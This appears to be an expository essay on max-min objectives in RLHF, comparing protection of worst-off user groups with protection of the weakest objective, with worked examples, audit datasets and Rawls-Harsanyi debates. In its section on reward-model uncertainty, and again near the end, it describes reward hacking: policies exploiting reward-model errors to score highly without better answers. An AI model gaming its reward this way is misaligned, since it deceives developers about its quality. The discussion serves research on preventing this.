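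Suppose the reference model gives two answers equally often, and $\beta = 1$. One answer scores 1 for harmlessness and 5 for helpfulness, and the other scores 0 and 6. MaxMin-RLHF's formula, applied to these two objectives, would train only for harmlessness and give the more harmless answer 73% of the time. MPO would give each answer half the time. If the zero points of the rewards are arbitrary, MPO's choice makes more sense, because the gap between 1 and 5 is meaningless. If the scores instead measured how well the model served two groups on a common scale, MPO would not account for how much worse off one group was.

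Fast RL applies the language of fairness only to rewards. Li and colleagues take the idea of reducing "disparity" from fairness theory and call the weights on their reward functions "group weights". In the dialogue test, those functions included BLEU and METEOR, which both compare short runs of words with a reference reply. A lower score on BLEU than on METEOR is not unfair to anyone. The developer can also drop BLEU if it proves uninformative, whereas dropping a group of users because it is hard to serve would defeat the purpose of worst-group training. Li and colleagues claim a more balanced improvement across rewards, and their experiments address that claim, so their wording misleads only readers who take "fair" to mean fair to users.

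### What carries over

Borrowing methods in this way makes sense because a max-min algorithm works the same whatever the rewards represent, once a developer has chosen the rewards and how to average them. Fast RL and group robust preference optimization use the same weight update, apart from a sign. Son and colleagues' result about equal values at the solution would also hold for groups of people who send the same prompts, so using the general form saves researchers from proving the same theorem twice.

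Adapting an algorithm can still change the target by accident. Son and colleagues adapted max-min training from groups to objectives so they could compare it with their own method. For each prompt, the adapted version samples several answers, finds the objective with the lowest average reward and trains on that objective alone. It therefore takes the minimum before averaging over prompts, whereas MaxMin-RLHF takes it afterwards. As a result, a model that is unsafe on some prompts and unhelpful on others can look balanced under MaxMin-RLHF's rule but not under the adapted one.

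Even when the same algorithm is used for both targets, a claim about who benefits under one doesn't carry over to the other. Suppose a paper reports that the lowest objective score, averaged over users, rose from 0.60 to 0.70. If every group started at 0.60 on every objective, a group with 20% of the users could have fallen to 0.40 on all of them while everyone else rose to 0.775, which still averages to 0.70. A gain for the worst-off group can also hide a loss on an objective. If helpfulness rises from 0.60 to 0.90 for every group and harmlessness falls from 0.60 to 0.50, each group's equally weighted score rises from 0.60 to 0.70.

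### A minimum over guesses

Some max-min training guards against errors in the reward model rather than protecting users or objectives. Suppose a developer fits ten reward models to the same human comparisons, starting each from different random parameters. All ten estimate the same true reward. A policy trained on one of them may learn to exploit its errors, earning high rewards without giving better answers, which researchers call reward hacking. Scoring each answer by the lowest of the ten rewards makes this harder, because a bad answer then scores well only if all ten models overrate it.

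Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a rule that lies between the average and the minimum. An opponent may put more weight on the pessimistic reward models but pays a KL cost for moving away from equal weights. With $K$ models that give an answer the rewards $R_1, \dots, R_K$, the answer's effective reward $\tilde r$ is the number for which

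$$e^{-\tilde r/\beta} = \frac{e^{-R_1/\beta} + \dots + e^{-R_K/\beta}}{K}.$$

If eight of ten reward models score an answer 1 and two score it 0, the average is 0.8 and the minimum is 0. The formula gives 0.70 at $\beta = 1$ and 0.16 at $\beta = 0.1$. Hahami and colleagues recommend the strict minimum when the reward model could be arbitrarily wrong. They point to earlier experiments in which the minimum did worse than the average because there were too few reward models or their errors were too similar.

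The guesses don't have to be separate models. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization for Offline Learning* (Ahmed, Wang and Wang, 2026) uses one estimated reward for each answer, with a margin of error, and takes the estimate minus the margin as the worst case. An answer with an estimate of 1.0 and a margin of 0.6 therefore ranks below one with an estimate of 0.8 and a margin of 0.1. The margin is larger for answers that appear in few comparisons, which can work against a small group of users because the answers that only they like may have the least data.

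Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider every possible reward that has a given correlation $\rho$ with the developer's imperfect reward $R$, measured on the reference policy's behaviour. With $R$ scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 under the reference policy, maximising the worst case amounts to solving

$$\max_{\pi}\ \rho\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R] - \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R]^2}.$$

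The $\chi^2$ term, like the KL divergence, measures how far the policy's behaviour has moved from the reference policy's. The penalty disappears if the correlation is perfect. At a correlation of 0.6, the reward has a weight of 0.6 and the penalty a weight of 0.8. Liu and colleagues tested the method in five reward-hacking environments inspired by real-world problems. Its worst-case results were better than those of an earlier method that also penalised departures from the reference policy.

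More data can resolve uncertainty about one true reward, but it may not resolve a disagreement between groups of users. Suppose two reward models score an answer 0.9 and 0.2. If both are estimates of one true reward, further comparisons may show that 0.9 was right, and the low score then no longer matters. If they represent two groups, more data may only confirm that the second group dislikes the answer.

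Guarding against reward-model error therefore doesn't protect minorities. In the earlier example of cheerful answers, ten reward models fitted to the pooled labels would all predict 74% with enough data. Their lowest score would then be almost the same as their average, and would reflect the minority's wishes no better.

The same mathematics can still describe people if the scores come from them. *DARC* (2026) ranks candidate answers by a KL-robust rule based on several people's preferences, or on automatic estimates of how much people would disagree. A low score can then mean that somebody dislikes the answer, so averaging it away disregards that person's preference, which correcting a faulty reward model doesn't do.

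### Two methods called GRPO

Ramesh and colleagues abbreviate group robust preference optimization as GRPO. That abbreviation more often stands for group relative policy optimization, which Shao and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* in 2024.

| | Group robust preference optimization | Group relative policy optimization |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of "group" | People or prompts whose results count together | Several answers to one prompt |
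| Training data | Recorded comparisons between answers | New answers, scored by a reward |
| What gets more weight | The group with the higher loss | Answers that score above the others |
| Minimum over users or objectives | Yes | No |

The name alone doesn't always identify the method. Son and colleagues call the method of Shao and colleagues "Group Relative Preference Optimization" in their experiments and use its correct name in an appendix. Their max-min baseline, "Maxmin-GRPO", also builds on that method, although Ramesh co-wrote the paper. Hahami and colleagues also use "GRPO" for the method of Shao and colleagues. If a paper's method samples several answers to each prompt and compares their rewards, it is almost certainly group relative policy optimization, which on its own does nothing for the worst-off users or the weakest objective.

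### Checking a paper

A few questions usually show what a max-min paper can claim:

1. What does the minimum range over in the formula? Words such as "group", "fair" and "pluralistic" in the title are weak evidence.
2. Where did the reward functions come from? They may come from different people, from different criteria, or from repeated attempts to fit the same data.
3. Does each simulated user care about only one thing? If so, the experiment may not be able to separate the worst-off group from the weakest objective.
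4. Do the results list scores by group, by objective or both? A claim about a group needs that group's scores, on its own prompts and by its own standards.
5. If the paper protects users only through the unknown-weights argument, do those users share prompts and standards?
6. Would more data make the disagreement between the rewards disappear? If it would, the method is guarding against error in the reward model.
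7. What does GRPO stand for?

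## Can one model be trained for both?

A developer can protect both weak objectives and badly served groups in the same model by choosing one rule to combine objectives within each group and another to combine the groups. Training on a single reward leaves both choices implicit. *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models* (Shapira, Xiong and Singh) describes the usual result as a "majoritarian compromise" across objectives and people.

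### Projection optimisation

Projection optimisation, Xiong and Singh's method, keeps the two choices separate. All groups share the same objective scores $s_1, \dots, s_K$, but each group $g$ combines them using a power mean with its own weights $w_{gk}$ and exponent $q_g$. Depending on the exponent, the result can range from the weighted average to the minimum. One group can therefore let high helpfulness make up for low harmlessness, while another judges the model by its weakest score.

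Each group also has a demand $c_g$, the lowest combined score it accepts. The score combinations that meet the demand form the group's *target set*:

$$W_g = \left\{ (s_1, \dots, s_K) : \Big(\sum_k w_{gk}\, s_k^{\,q_g}\Big)^{1/q_g} \ge c_g \right\}.$$

Suppose group A requires the average of a model's helpfulness and harmlessness scores to be at least 0.7, while group B requires the lower of the two scores to be at least 0.6. A model that scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.5 for harmlessness satisfies only group A. One that scores 0.6 on both satisfies only group B, and one that scores 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.6 for harmlessness satisfies both groups.

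The algorithm finds the nearest point that meets the demands and uses the gap to set the weights for the next round of training. If the scores are 0.9 and 0.5, the nearest point acceptable to both groups is 0.9 and 0.6, so the next round puts all the weight on harmlessness. If the scores are 0.6 and 0.6, the nearest acceptable point is 0.7 and 0.7, so the weights are equal. Each round is ordinary training on a weighted sum. The algorithm then averages the scores of all the policies so far, measures the new gap and repeats.

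Two rounds of training can be enough. If the target is 0.7 on both objectives and the first policy scores 0.4 on harmlessness and 1.0 on the other objective, the second round trains for harmlessness alone. If the second policy scores 1.0 on harmlessness and 0.4 on the other objective, using each policy half the time gives 0.7 on both, though only on average.

Once the developer has trained one policy for each objective, she can get the policy for a weighted sum by combining those policies with the product formula that MPO uses. New weights or demands then require almost no further training.

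Xiong and Singh offer two goals for training with several groups. The first, *consensus*, is to reach scores that meet every group's demand, so the target is the overlap of all the target sets. The second, *malfare*, is to minimise a power mean of the groups' distances to their own target sets, $\left(\sum_g \zeta_g\, d_g^{\,r}\right)^{1/r}$, where $d_g$ is the group's distance, $\zeta_g$ is its weight, and $r$ is at least 1.

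The goals can differ sharply when no model can satisfy everyone. Suppose group A has 90% of the users and demands a helpfulness score of 0.8, group B has the other 10% and demands a harmlessness score of 0.8, and the two scores can't total more than 1.2. If the malfare weights match the groups' sizes, the best results are as follows.

| Goal | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | A's shortfall | B's shortfall |
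|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Malfare, $r = 1$ | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Malfare, $r = 2$ | 0.76 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| Malfare, very large $r$ | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Minimizing malfare with a small exponent $r$ leaves the minority with almost all of the shortfall. A developer who wants to protect the worst-off group needs a large $r$, whatever exponents the groups use in their own objectives.

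A group's distance to its target set also isn't quite the same as the shortfall in its own score. If two groups are each 0.10 short of their demands, one that weights two objectives equally lies 0.14 from its target set, while one that cares about only one objective lies 0.10 away. Under malfare, the first group is therefore worse off.

Xiong and Singh tested projection optimisation on Llama-2-7B with reward models for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. With equal weights, it ended 0.015 from the target set, compared with 0.078 and 0.103 for two other methods. It should do well on this measure because it minimises distance to the target. MaxMin-RLHF did better at raising the minimum for harmlessness and humour, with a lowest score of 1.146 against 1.097. But MaxMin-RLHF trains a new policy for each new set of rewards, so a developer who often changes the weights might accept the slightly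 lower minimum from projection optimisation.

The test with several groups used two artificial groups. Projection optimisation had the best result in three of five settings in one comparison and in four of five in another. Both groups shared the same reward models, so the test shows that the method can reconcile different priorities. It did not cover groups that send different prompts or disagree about what is harmless.

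The method has the same restriction, because no choice of weights or exponents can recover a difference between groups that a shared score hides. Mathematically, each cell of the score table could have its own score, with each group's demand applying only to its own row. Each round would still be a weighted sum, now over cells, but the developer would need data for every cell.

### Training for every cell

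The worst-cell target is the most direct way to protect both, but 10 groups and 6 objectives make 60 cells to measure. Suppose a developer has 6,000 answers, each graded on all six objectives. If the groups are equally large, each cell has 600 grades, and a score of 80% has a standard error of 1.6 points. A group with 1% of the answers has only 60 grades per cell, which raises the standard error to 5.2 points.

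Training needs even more data than measurement. A separate reward model for each cell would divide 60,000 comparisons into 60 sets of 1,000. Using one harmlessness model for all groups avoids this, but assumes they share a standard of harmlessness. SharedRep-RLHF's shared layer is a compromise, though the method's results on mathematics suggest that sharing can hurt groups with little in common.

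One difficult cell can also hold back the rest. Suppose factual accuracy in one language can't rise above 0.55 because the model has seen too little text in it. The worst-cell score is then at most 0.55 even if the other 59 cells reach 0.80, and it wouldn't drop if they all fell to 0.55. Training would keep putting weight on a cell that can't improve.

It helps to break ties by comparing models on their lowest cell first, then on the second lowest, and so on. Measured scores rarely tie exactly, so the developer has to decide how small a difference to ignore. The smooth rule mentioned earlier, which sums $-e^{-\tau s}$ over the cells, is easier to train on. At $\tau = 10$, a cell at 0.55 gets 17% of the weight when the other 59 are at 0.80, compared with 100% under a strict minimum and 1.7% under a plain average.

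If a cell is low for lack of data, collecting more will usually help more than any change of weights. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, study how to divide a limited number of human labels among people when an AI model labels the remaining comparisons. For each comparison, they estimate how wrong the AI label is likely to be. The priority of asking person $i$ is then roughly

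$$\text{expected error} \times w_i \times (U_i + 0.5)^{\rho - 1},$$

where $w_i$ is the importance the developer gives that person and $U_i$ measures how accurately the labels already represent their preferences. A lower $\rho$ gives more priority to people whose labels are inaccurate. At $\rho = -5$, a person with $U_i = 0.7$ gets about two and a half times the priority of a person with $U_i = 0.9$, if the expected errors and weights are equal.

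Ding and colleagues tested this setting on simulated people, giving double weight to a random tenth of them. With human labels for 20% of the comparisons, the trained policies recovered 75% to 86% of the average predictive-accuracy gap between training on AI labels alone and training on true labels alone. Ding and colleagues also prove that choosing labels to maximise average accuracy can leave a group badly represented even when the budget could have met every group's needs. The method uses one overall preference for each comparison, but the same rule could divide labels among cells.

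### Guarantees for overlapping groups

Ten yes-or-no characteristics, such as being a nurse or speaking Swahili, can form up to 1,024 groups, or up to 6,144 cells with six objectives. Brodkey and colleagues avoid training for each combination by keeping one *specialist* for each group. A specialist is a probability distribution over a fixed list of answers.

A Swahili-speaking nurse gets answers from a weighted mixture of the specialists for nurses, for Swahili speakers and for everyone. When she compares two answers, the algorithm updates all three specialists, so her comparison helps every group she belongs to. The algorithm also gives more weight to specialists that do better than the current mixture. The final policy averages the mixtures from every round of training.

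With enough data, the method guarantees that no fixed distribution over answers would beat the policy by more than a small margin in comparisons judged by any listed group. The margin depends on the number of comparisons from that group. Reaching the same margin for a group with 1% of the users takes 25 times as many total comparisons across all groups as it does for a group with 25%.

Each group therefore has its own benchmark, as when a developer minimises the worst regret, but Brodkey and colleagues limit the margin for every group at once.

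In the coffee experiment described earlier, serving one of the four coffees at random gave the worst group a ratio of 1.12, nearly as good as the new method's 1.08 and better than the 1.28 from training that ignored the groups. That training raised the average rating over all users but lowered it for several groups.

Random choice did much worse in a second experiment, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 played 16 types of reader and rated six written answers to why the sky is blue. The worst group's ratio was 1.07 with the new method, 1.36 with training that ignored the groups and 1.74 with random choice. Random choice did badly partly because two of the six answers were wrong.

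Both experiments had a single question and a handful of possible answers, far fewer than a language model can produce. The method also gives each user one overall value for each answer, so it protects groups but not objectives. If a group's favourite answer is dangerous, matching that group's best fixed choice may mean giving the dangerous answer. The developer can prevent this by removing unsafe answers from the list before training.

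### Personalisation and third parties

Personalised models go further and adapt to each user. Lee and colleagues note that training a separate model for each set of weights takes one run per preference, and there are usually far more preferences to serve than objectives. With 100 sets of weights and three objectives, that means 100 runs, compared with three for methods that train one model per objective and combine them. Lee and colleagues avoid this by training one model that takes the weights from its prompt.

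Personalisation doesn't necessarily help the worst-off users. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* reports 65.8% accuracy at picking a user's next film from four candidates, compared with 63.8% for the standard algorithm. These are averages over all users, so the gain may have gone mostly to people whose tastes were already easy to predict. The method also requires knowing each user's preference group or inferring it from past behaviour.

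One advantage of personalised models, proved by Collina and colleagues, is that adding a user with arbitrary preferences to the market leaves existing users' guarantees intact. With anonymous models, a new user can break those guarantees. The proof assumes that each user's benefit depends only on that user's own action and the state of the world, which rules out cases where one person's use of a model hurts someone else.

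Real users can harm others. If a fraudster asks for a convincing letter to a pensioner, a model that adapts fully to the fraudster's wishes will write it. The pensioner isn't a user, so they have no row in the score table. Only the harmlessness column can represent their interests, and it can't if the user sets its weight to zero. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) warn in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* that a user's preferences may conflict with other people's interests, or with the user's own when the user is short-sighted or badly informed.

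A developer can deal with third parties by taking harm to others out of the user's control. If $h$ is the objective that measures how well the model avoids such harm, she can solve

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{g} \sum_{k \ne h} w_{gk}\, s_{gk}(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad s_{gh}(\pi) \ge c \ \text{ for every group } g.$$

The model's answers to every group then have to meet the same safety floor, and the model serves the worst-off group as well as it can within that limit. Groups can weight brevity and detail differently, but the limit on harm to others is the same for all of them. The floor applies to the average across each group's requests, so a few very harmful answers could go unnoticed unless the developer also measures severity.

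### Lessons from measuring poverty

The United Nations' Human Development Index, like the Human Poverty Index, is a column-first measure. It combines national figures for health, education and income, so it can't show whether the same people are ill, unschooled and poor. Haughton and Khandker (2013), in *Notes on Multidimensional Poverty*, describe it as a summary of countrywide "attainments".

*Counting and Multidimensional Poverty Measurement* (Alkire and Foster, 2008) starts with each person and uses two cutoffs. The first decides whether a person is deprived in a given dimension, such as schooling. The second sets how many deprivations a person must have to count as poor. The adjusted headcount ratio is the share of people who are poor multiplied by the average share of dimensions in which they are deprived.

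For example, an assistant might have four users and four equally important objectives, with each objective failing for exactly one user. All four failures could fall on the same user, or each user could have one. The table applies the ratio to both cases, with "badly served" in place of "poor".

| Failures needed to count as badly served | Ratio if one user has all four | Ratio if each user has one |
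|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% × 100% = 0.25 | 100% × 25% = 0.25 |
| 2 | 25% × 100% = 0.25 | 0 |
| 4 | 25% × 100% = 0.25 | 0 |

The average over objectives is the same in both cases. The adjusted headcount ratio is also the same if one failure is enough to count a user as badly served, because it then equals the overall failure rate. The ratio reflects the concentration of failures on one person only if the cutoff is two or more, but it then leaves out users with a single failure, even a serious one. Reporting the ratio's two factors separately avoids this problem, since 25% of users are badly served in one case and 100% in the other.

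A cutoff of one is closest to the worst-cell target, under which a single low score makes a model bad. According to *Counting Approaches*, most poverty studies use this cutoff or an intermediate one, and very few require deprivation in every dimension.

The Alkire-Foster method doesn't need a common scale for the objectives. A developer could require 99% of a user's answers to be safe and 80% to be correct, then count how many of these thresholds are missed for each user. A correctness score of 20% then counts the same as one of 79%, so the count is better for identifying badly served users than as a training target. *The Alkire-Foster Counting Methodology* leaves many choices, such as where to set the thresholds, to whoever applies the method.

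Counting deprivations also requires better data, because every dimension must be measured for the same person. An index of national averages can take health from one survey and schooling from another.

### Data for an audit of both

To check a model for both kinds of weakness, an auditor needs records that link a person, a prompt, an answer and a score on every objective. Prompts that people write themselves show how well the model serves their needs, while prompts whose answers everyone rates show whether groups apply different standards to the same answer. Two public datasets, DICES and PRISM, each supply part of this data.

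*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor et al., 2023) collected people's judgments of the safety of chatbot conversations. In DICES-350, one part of the dataset, 123 Americans each rated the same 350 conversations on 16 criteria covering harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political affiliation and policy violations. Differences between groups' ratings therefore can't come from different prompts.

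However, the groups are small. After removing careless raters, Aroyo and colleagues had 104 people across three age groups and five ethnic groups, or about seven people on average for each combination of age and ethnicity. Seven people who each rate 350 conversations give 2,450 ratings, but those ratings reflect only seven people's opinions.

The overall safety rating takes each rater's worst criterion first, so a conversation counts as unsafe for a rater who answers "yes" to any question about a safety problem. It then averages over raters. The worst-objective target uses the opposite order, averaging over raters before taking the worst criterion. An auditor can calculate that result too, using the ratings for the separate criteria.

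In DICES, the safety experts disagreed with the majority of raters on 34% of the conversations. In 30% the experts said unsafe and the majority said safe, and in 4% the reverse. A model could therefore look much safer by the raters' standards than by the experts'. The dataset has no scores for helpfulness, and the raters didn't write the prompts, so it can't show which group gets the least useful answers.

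PRISM covers far more people and lets them choose what to ask. Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 participants, born in 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. Participants rated up to four answers to each opening prompt on a scale from 1 to 100. They also described themselves and said how much they cared about qualities such as factuality, creativity and safety.

Those stated priorities look like the group weights that projection optimisation needs, but weights based on them may not predict what users want in practice, because the priorities correlated only weakly with the reasons people gave after real conversations. Factuality, fluency and helpfulness had average importance scores of 86 to 89 out of 100, with little disagreement. Reflecting the user's values averaged 54, with much more disagreement (a standard deviation of 26).

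Participants rated the separate qualities only for the model they had liked best, which is a more serious gap for an audit. The rejected answers have an overall score but no score for factuality or safety. Averages of the detailed ratings would therefore make the models look better than they are. The ratings also don't provide the comparisons on each objective needed to train separate reward models.

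PRISM shows why an audit should keep track of who gave each rating. Kirk and colleagues simulated letting different sets of participants choose one model for everybody. Models chosen by 100 white participants tended to get a higher average score across the whole population than models chosen by 100 representative participants, but they left non-white participants worse off. The American sample's most popular model was the first choice only 45% of the time when it appeared among four answers.

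| | DICES-350 | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| People | 104 after quality checks | 1,500 |
| Prompts | Same conversations for everyone | Each person's own |
| Scores | 16 safety criteria | Overall score for each answer, detailed ratings for the favourite model |
| Main gap for an audit | No helpfulness scores | No detailed ratings for rejected answers |

Both datasets are in English, so neither can be used to measure a gap between English and Swahili speakers. A new audit could ask people to write prompts in their own language, rate a common set of translated prompts, and grade every answer on every objective. With 10 groups of 100 people, 20 answers per person and 6 objectives, it would collect 120,000 scores, or 2,000 for each of the 60 pairs of group and objective. Ratings from the same person tend to be similar, so the 2,000 scores for each pair would carry less information than 2,000 independent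 ratings. Recruiting more people would usually improve comparisons between groups more than asking each person for more ratings.

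## Do the reasons for one target support the other?

The main argument for helping the worst-off group is that one person's gain doesn't make up for another person's loss. If a change to a model improves its answers in English and worsens them in Swahili, Swahili speakers don't benefit from the better English answers. A gain can make up for a loss when the same person has both, as when someone puts up with discomfort at the dentist to avoid greater harm later. The philosopher John Rawls raised this objection to utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the most total well-being. *The Separateness of Persons Objection* quotes his complaint that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons".

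*sacrifice and separate persons* (2005) quotes the philosopher R. M. Hare's reply that concern for separate people means giving equal weight to each person's interests. Equal weighting doesn't compensate the Swahili speakers, but if the developer helps them at the English speakers' expense, nobody compensates the English speakers either. The argument therefore also needs the premise that a loss matters more when it falls on someone who already has less.

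The argument is also about individual people, so a developer who accepts it should treat group scores only as a stand-in for individual ones.

### Rawls's difference principle

Rawls's difference principle requires a society to arrange economic inequalities "to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Argument for the Difference Principle and the Four Stage Sequence*, his main reason is reciprocity, meaning that better-off people may gain only in ways that also benefit the worst-off. He measured advantage by *primary goods* such as income, wealth and positions of responsibility, which he presumed everyone wants. The least advantaged are the lowest income class, for example unskilled workers. A society may not trade basic liberties for economic gains.

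None of this concerns satisfaction with a chatbot's answers. A rich executive who writes in Swahili may be in a model's worst-off group and still be among the most advantaged people in her society. The principle is more relevant to a model that people depend on for schooling, medical care or work, because its bad answers can affect their income and opportunities.

Chakraborty and colleagues take their egalitarian rule from Sen, who criticised it. In *Equality of What?*, Sen (1979) examines a version called *leximin*, which breaks ties by comparing the second worst-off person, then the third, and so on. Suppose three groups score 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9 under one model, and 0.5, 0.7 and 0.7 under another. The models tie under max-min, but leximin favours the second because its second worst-off group scores 0.7 rather than 0.6.

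### Large sacrifices for small gains

Sen objects that leximin ignores how much people gain or lose. For two people, leximin favours well-being levels of 3 and 2 over 4 and 1. It also favours 3 and 2 over 10 and 1, even though the better-off person loses 7 and the other gains only 1.

The rule also ignores how many people lose. Sen reports a proof that, under two standard conditions, full leximin follows even if a worse-off person gets priority over only one better-off person, not over several at once. Suppose one person is at 1 and a million others are at 10. Each step lowers one of the million to 2 and raises the worst-off person by half a millionth. Under the limited priority, each step is an improvement, because it affects only two people and the worse-off one gains. If every step is an improvement, so is the whole series, which leaves the worst-off person at 1.5 and everyone else at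 2.

In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, Harsanyi (1975) asks, as Rawls does, which rules people would choose if they didn't know their own position in society. He argues that a rational person would assume an equal chance of being anyone, and would therefore want the highest average well-being. In his view, choosing by max-min amounts to treating the worst position as almost certain.

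In one of Harsanyi's examples, two patients have pneumonia and there is enough antibiotic for only one. The first is otherwise healthy, while the second has terminal cancer and would gain a few months of life from the drug. The difference principle would give the drug to the second patient, who is worse off, and Harsanyi considers this plainly wrong. He quotes Rawls's reply that max-min is "a macro not a micro principle", not intended for a doctor's choice between patients. Harsanyi answers that a country faces the same choice when it divides medical resources among hundreds of thousands of people.

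Rawls's reply wouldn't help a developer even if it succeeded, because deciding whose answers to improve in one model is much more like the doctor's decision than like designing an economy.

### Priority and levelling down

*Equality or Priority?* (Parfit, 1995) describes the *priority view*, on which a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, but a large enough benefit to someone better off can outweigh it. One way to quantify this is to add the square roots of people's well-being. Well-being levels of 3 and 2 then total 3.15, more than the 3.00 for 4 and 1 but less than the 4.16 for 10 and 1. This rule therefore accepts a loss of 1 to the better-off person for a gain of 1 to the worse-off person, but rejects a loss of 7 for the same gain. The square root is only an example, since Parfit leaves the amount of priority to judgement.

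The priority view doesn't value equality for its own sake. Parfit compares the worse-off to people at high altitude, who would find it just as hard to breathe if nobody lived lower down. Someone who thinks inequality is bad in itself has to accept that blinding all sighted people would be an improvement in one respect, even though it would help nobody. Parfit calls this the Levelling Down Objection. Egalitarians can answer that other values make the blinding wrong overall, but many people deny that it would be good in any respect.

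Max-min training mostly avoids the levelling-down objection, because making the better-off group worse off can't by itself raise the minimum. But it may not penalize levelling down. If the worst-off group can't get above 0.6, a model that gives that group 0.6 and the other group 0.9 ties with one that gives both groups 0.6. Leximin and the priority view both rank the first model higher.

Training that penalises differences between groups, like the variance penalty used by Zheng and colleagues, is more exposed. Tanji, Vaiter and Laguel (2026), in *Fairness-Informed Pareto Optimization*, demonstrated a related problem using a simple classifier trained on employment data. In all three samples, adding a fairness penalty produced models that could have improved for one sex without getting worse for the other. They note that minimising the highest group loss avoids this, although it may need a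 tie-break like leximin's.

### What people choose for others

People asked to choose for two strangers often protect the one who would do worse. In *How to Be Helpful to Multiple People at Once* (Gates, Griffiths and Dragan, 2020), participants played a hotel manager who serves one drink to two guests. Each participant saw 20 tables showing how much each guest would enjoy four drinks. In one table, three of the drinks had enjoyment scores of 5 and 8, 4 and 11, and 12 and 2 for the two guests. Of these, the first is the max-min choice and the second has the highest total.

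Gates and colleagues compared the choices with four rules: the highest minimum (max-min), the highest total, the highest single score and the most equal scores. Max-min best described the choices of 83% of the 36 people in the basic version, and of 63% to 83% when a robot was the manager.

In another version, participants imagined being one of the guests without knowing which, much like the situation in which Rawls expected people to protect the worst-off, but on a small scale. Max-min best described the choices of only 48% of participants, and maximizing the total fitted their pooled choices almost as well. Differences between the versions weren't statistically significant, so this is weak evidence for Harsanyi.

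When participants served two drinks in a row, they tended to protect the guest with the lower total over both. Max-min best described 87% of participants when Gates and colleagues added up the two drinks, compared with 58% and 46% when they analyzed the drinks separately. This supports averaging a group's results over many answers before taking the minimum.

The experiment doesn't test the strongest objection to max-min, because the sacrifices were small. No table offered a choice between, for example, scores of 5 and 5 and scores of 4 and 80. All the scores were positive and on a common scale, there were only two guests, and the participants were online workers in the United States. Each score was also a person's enjoyment, so the results don't show whether people want to protect the weakest of several objectives. The popularity of a rule also doesn't show that it is right.

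Gates and colleagues discuss earlier experiments suggesting that the reason for a low score matters. When Yaari and Bar-Hillel asked people to divide fruit between two recipients who needed a vitamin, 82% chose the max-min division. When the recipients differed only in their tastes, 28% did, and 35% chose the division with the highest total. Frohlich and colleagues found that people who didn't know their own future position preferred to maximize average income while guaranteeing everyone a minimum.

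### Reasons to protect an objective

Rawls objected that utilitarianism lets gains to some people justify losses to others. This objection gives no reason to raise the lowest objective score, because an objective such as brevity has no interests. If answers become longer and more accurate, the same user loses brevity and gains accuracy. Any reason to raise the lowest score has to come from how a low score affects people.

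One possible reason for targeting the worst-case objective is that doing well on one objective can't make up for some failures on another. A fluent translation with the wrong meaning is useless, and so is an accurate one that nobody can read. If an answer is only as good as the worse of its two qualities, the lower of its two scores measures its value, provided the scores are on a common scale.

For dangerous advice, training should set a minimum safety standard. A clear explanation doesn't make up for a lethal dose, but once the risk is low enough, reducing it further needn't take precedence over everything else. When the advice harms someone other than the user, Rawls's objection also applies, because the user's gain doesn't make up for the victim's loss. Rawls's theory has a similar structure, since it puts basic liberties first and raises the economic minimum only within the limits they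 set.

A developer may also not know how users weigh the objectives. As shown earlier, if users share prompts and standards, maximising the lowest objective score protects the worst-off conceivable user. This supports using a minimum, but whether it is a good reason depends on what the developer doesn't know. If many users with very different priorities will share the model, she must decide what is fair to them. If she is guessing one user's priorities, she must decide how much risk to take on that user's behalf. Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, warns that max-min as a standard of fairness and max-min as a rule for uncertainty are "two very different things".

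For the single user, Harsanyi's approach would treat every weighting as equally likely, so not knowing the weights leads to the plain average of the scores rather than the minimum. A model that scores 0.8 on helpfulness and 0.5 on harmlessness then has an expected score of 0.65, the same as with equal weights.

Rawls recommended max-min for only some uncertain choices. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his case for it fails if another option has a worst outcome that people could tolerate. Suppose the alternative to the first model scores 0.6 on both objectives. If every user could tolerate a score of 0.5, uncertainty alone is no reason to prefer the alternative. If 0.5 is intolerable, a floor of 0.55 would rule out the first model just as well as max-min does.

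The remaining reason is that training can degrade any quality the reward omits. Lu and Jiang's model, for example, stopped solving problems when they trained it only for conciseness. A floor guards against this directly, since the developer can require every measure to stay near the reference model's level. A minimum protects only the lowest score, so the others can fall until they reach it. Concentrating on the lowest-scoring objective can also lead the model to exploit errors in that objective's reward model, as Son and colleagues found with harmlessness. Neither a minimum nor a floor protects unmeasured qualities.

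### A medical assistant that is weak in one language

Suppose a medical assistant answers 9,500 questions a week in English, 95% of them correctly, and 500 in Swahili, 80% of them correctly. The developer can make only one improvement, which would raise accuracy to 96% in English or to 90% in Swahili. The English improvement would prevent 95 wrong answers a week and the Swahili one 50. A developer maximising average accuracy would choose English, while one using the worst-group target would choose Swahili. On the priority view, the developer should choose Swahili if preventing a wrong answer there matters more than 1.9 times as much as preventing one in English.

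She should improve accuracy in Swahili first. Swahili speakers get wrong answers four times as often as English speakers and need the information for their health, and English speakers would keep their current accuracy. The worst-objective target would give her little help, because accuracy over all users is 94.25%, which does not show the higher error rate in Swahili.

But the priority should have a limit. Suppose raising accuracy in Swahili by one point would lower it in English by two. That would prevent 5 wrong answers and cause 190, so she should refuse the trade, even though it would count as an improvement under the strict worst-group target. She also needs to set a minimum accuracy to decide whether 80% is good enough to offer medical advice in Swahili at all.

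### A helpful model that is sometimes dangerous

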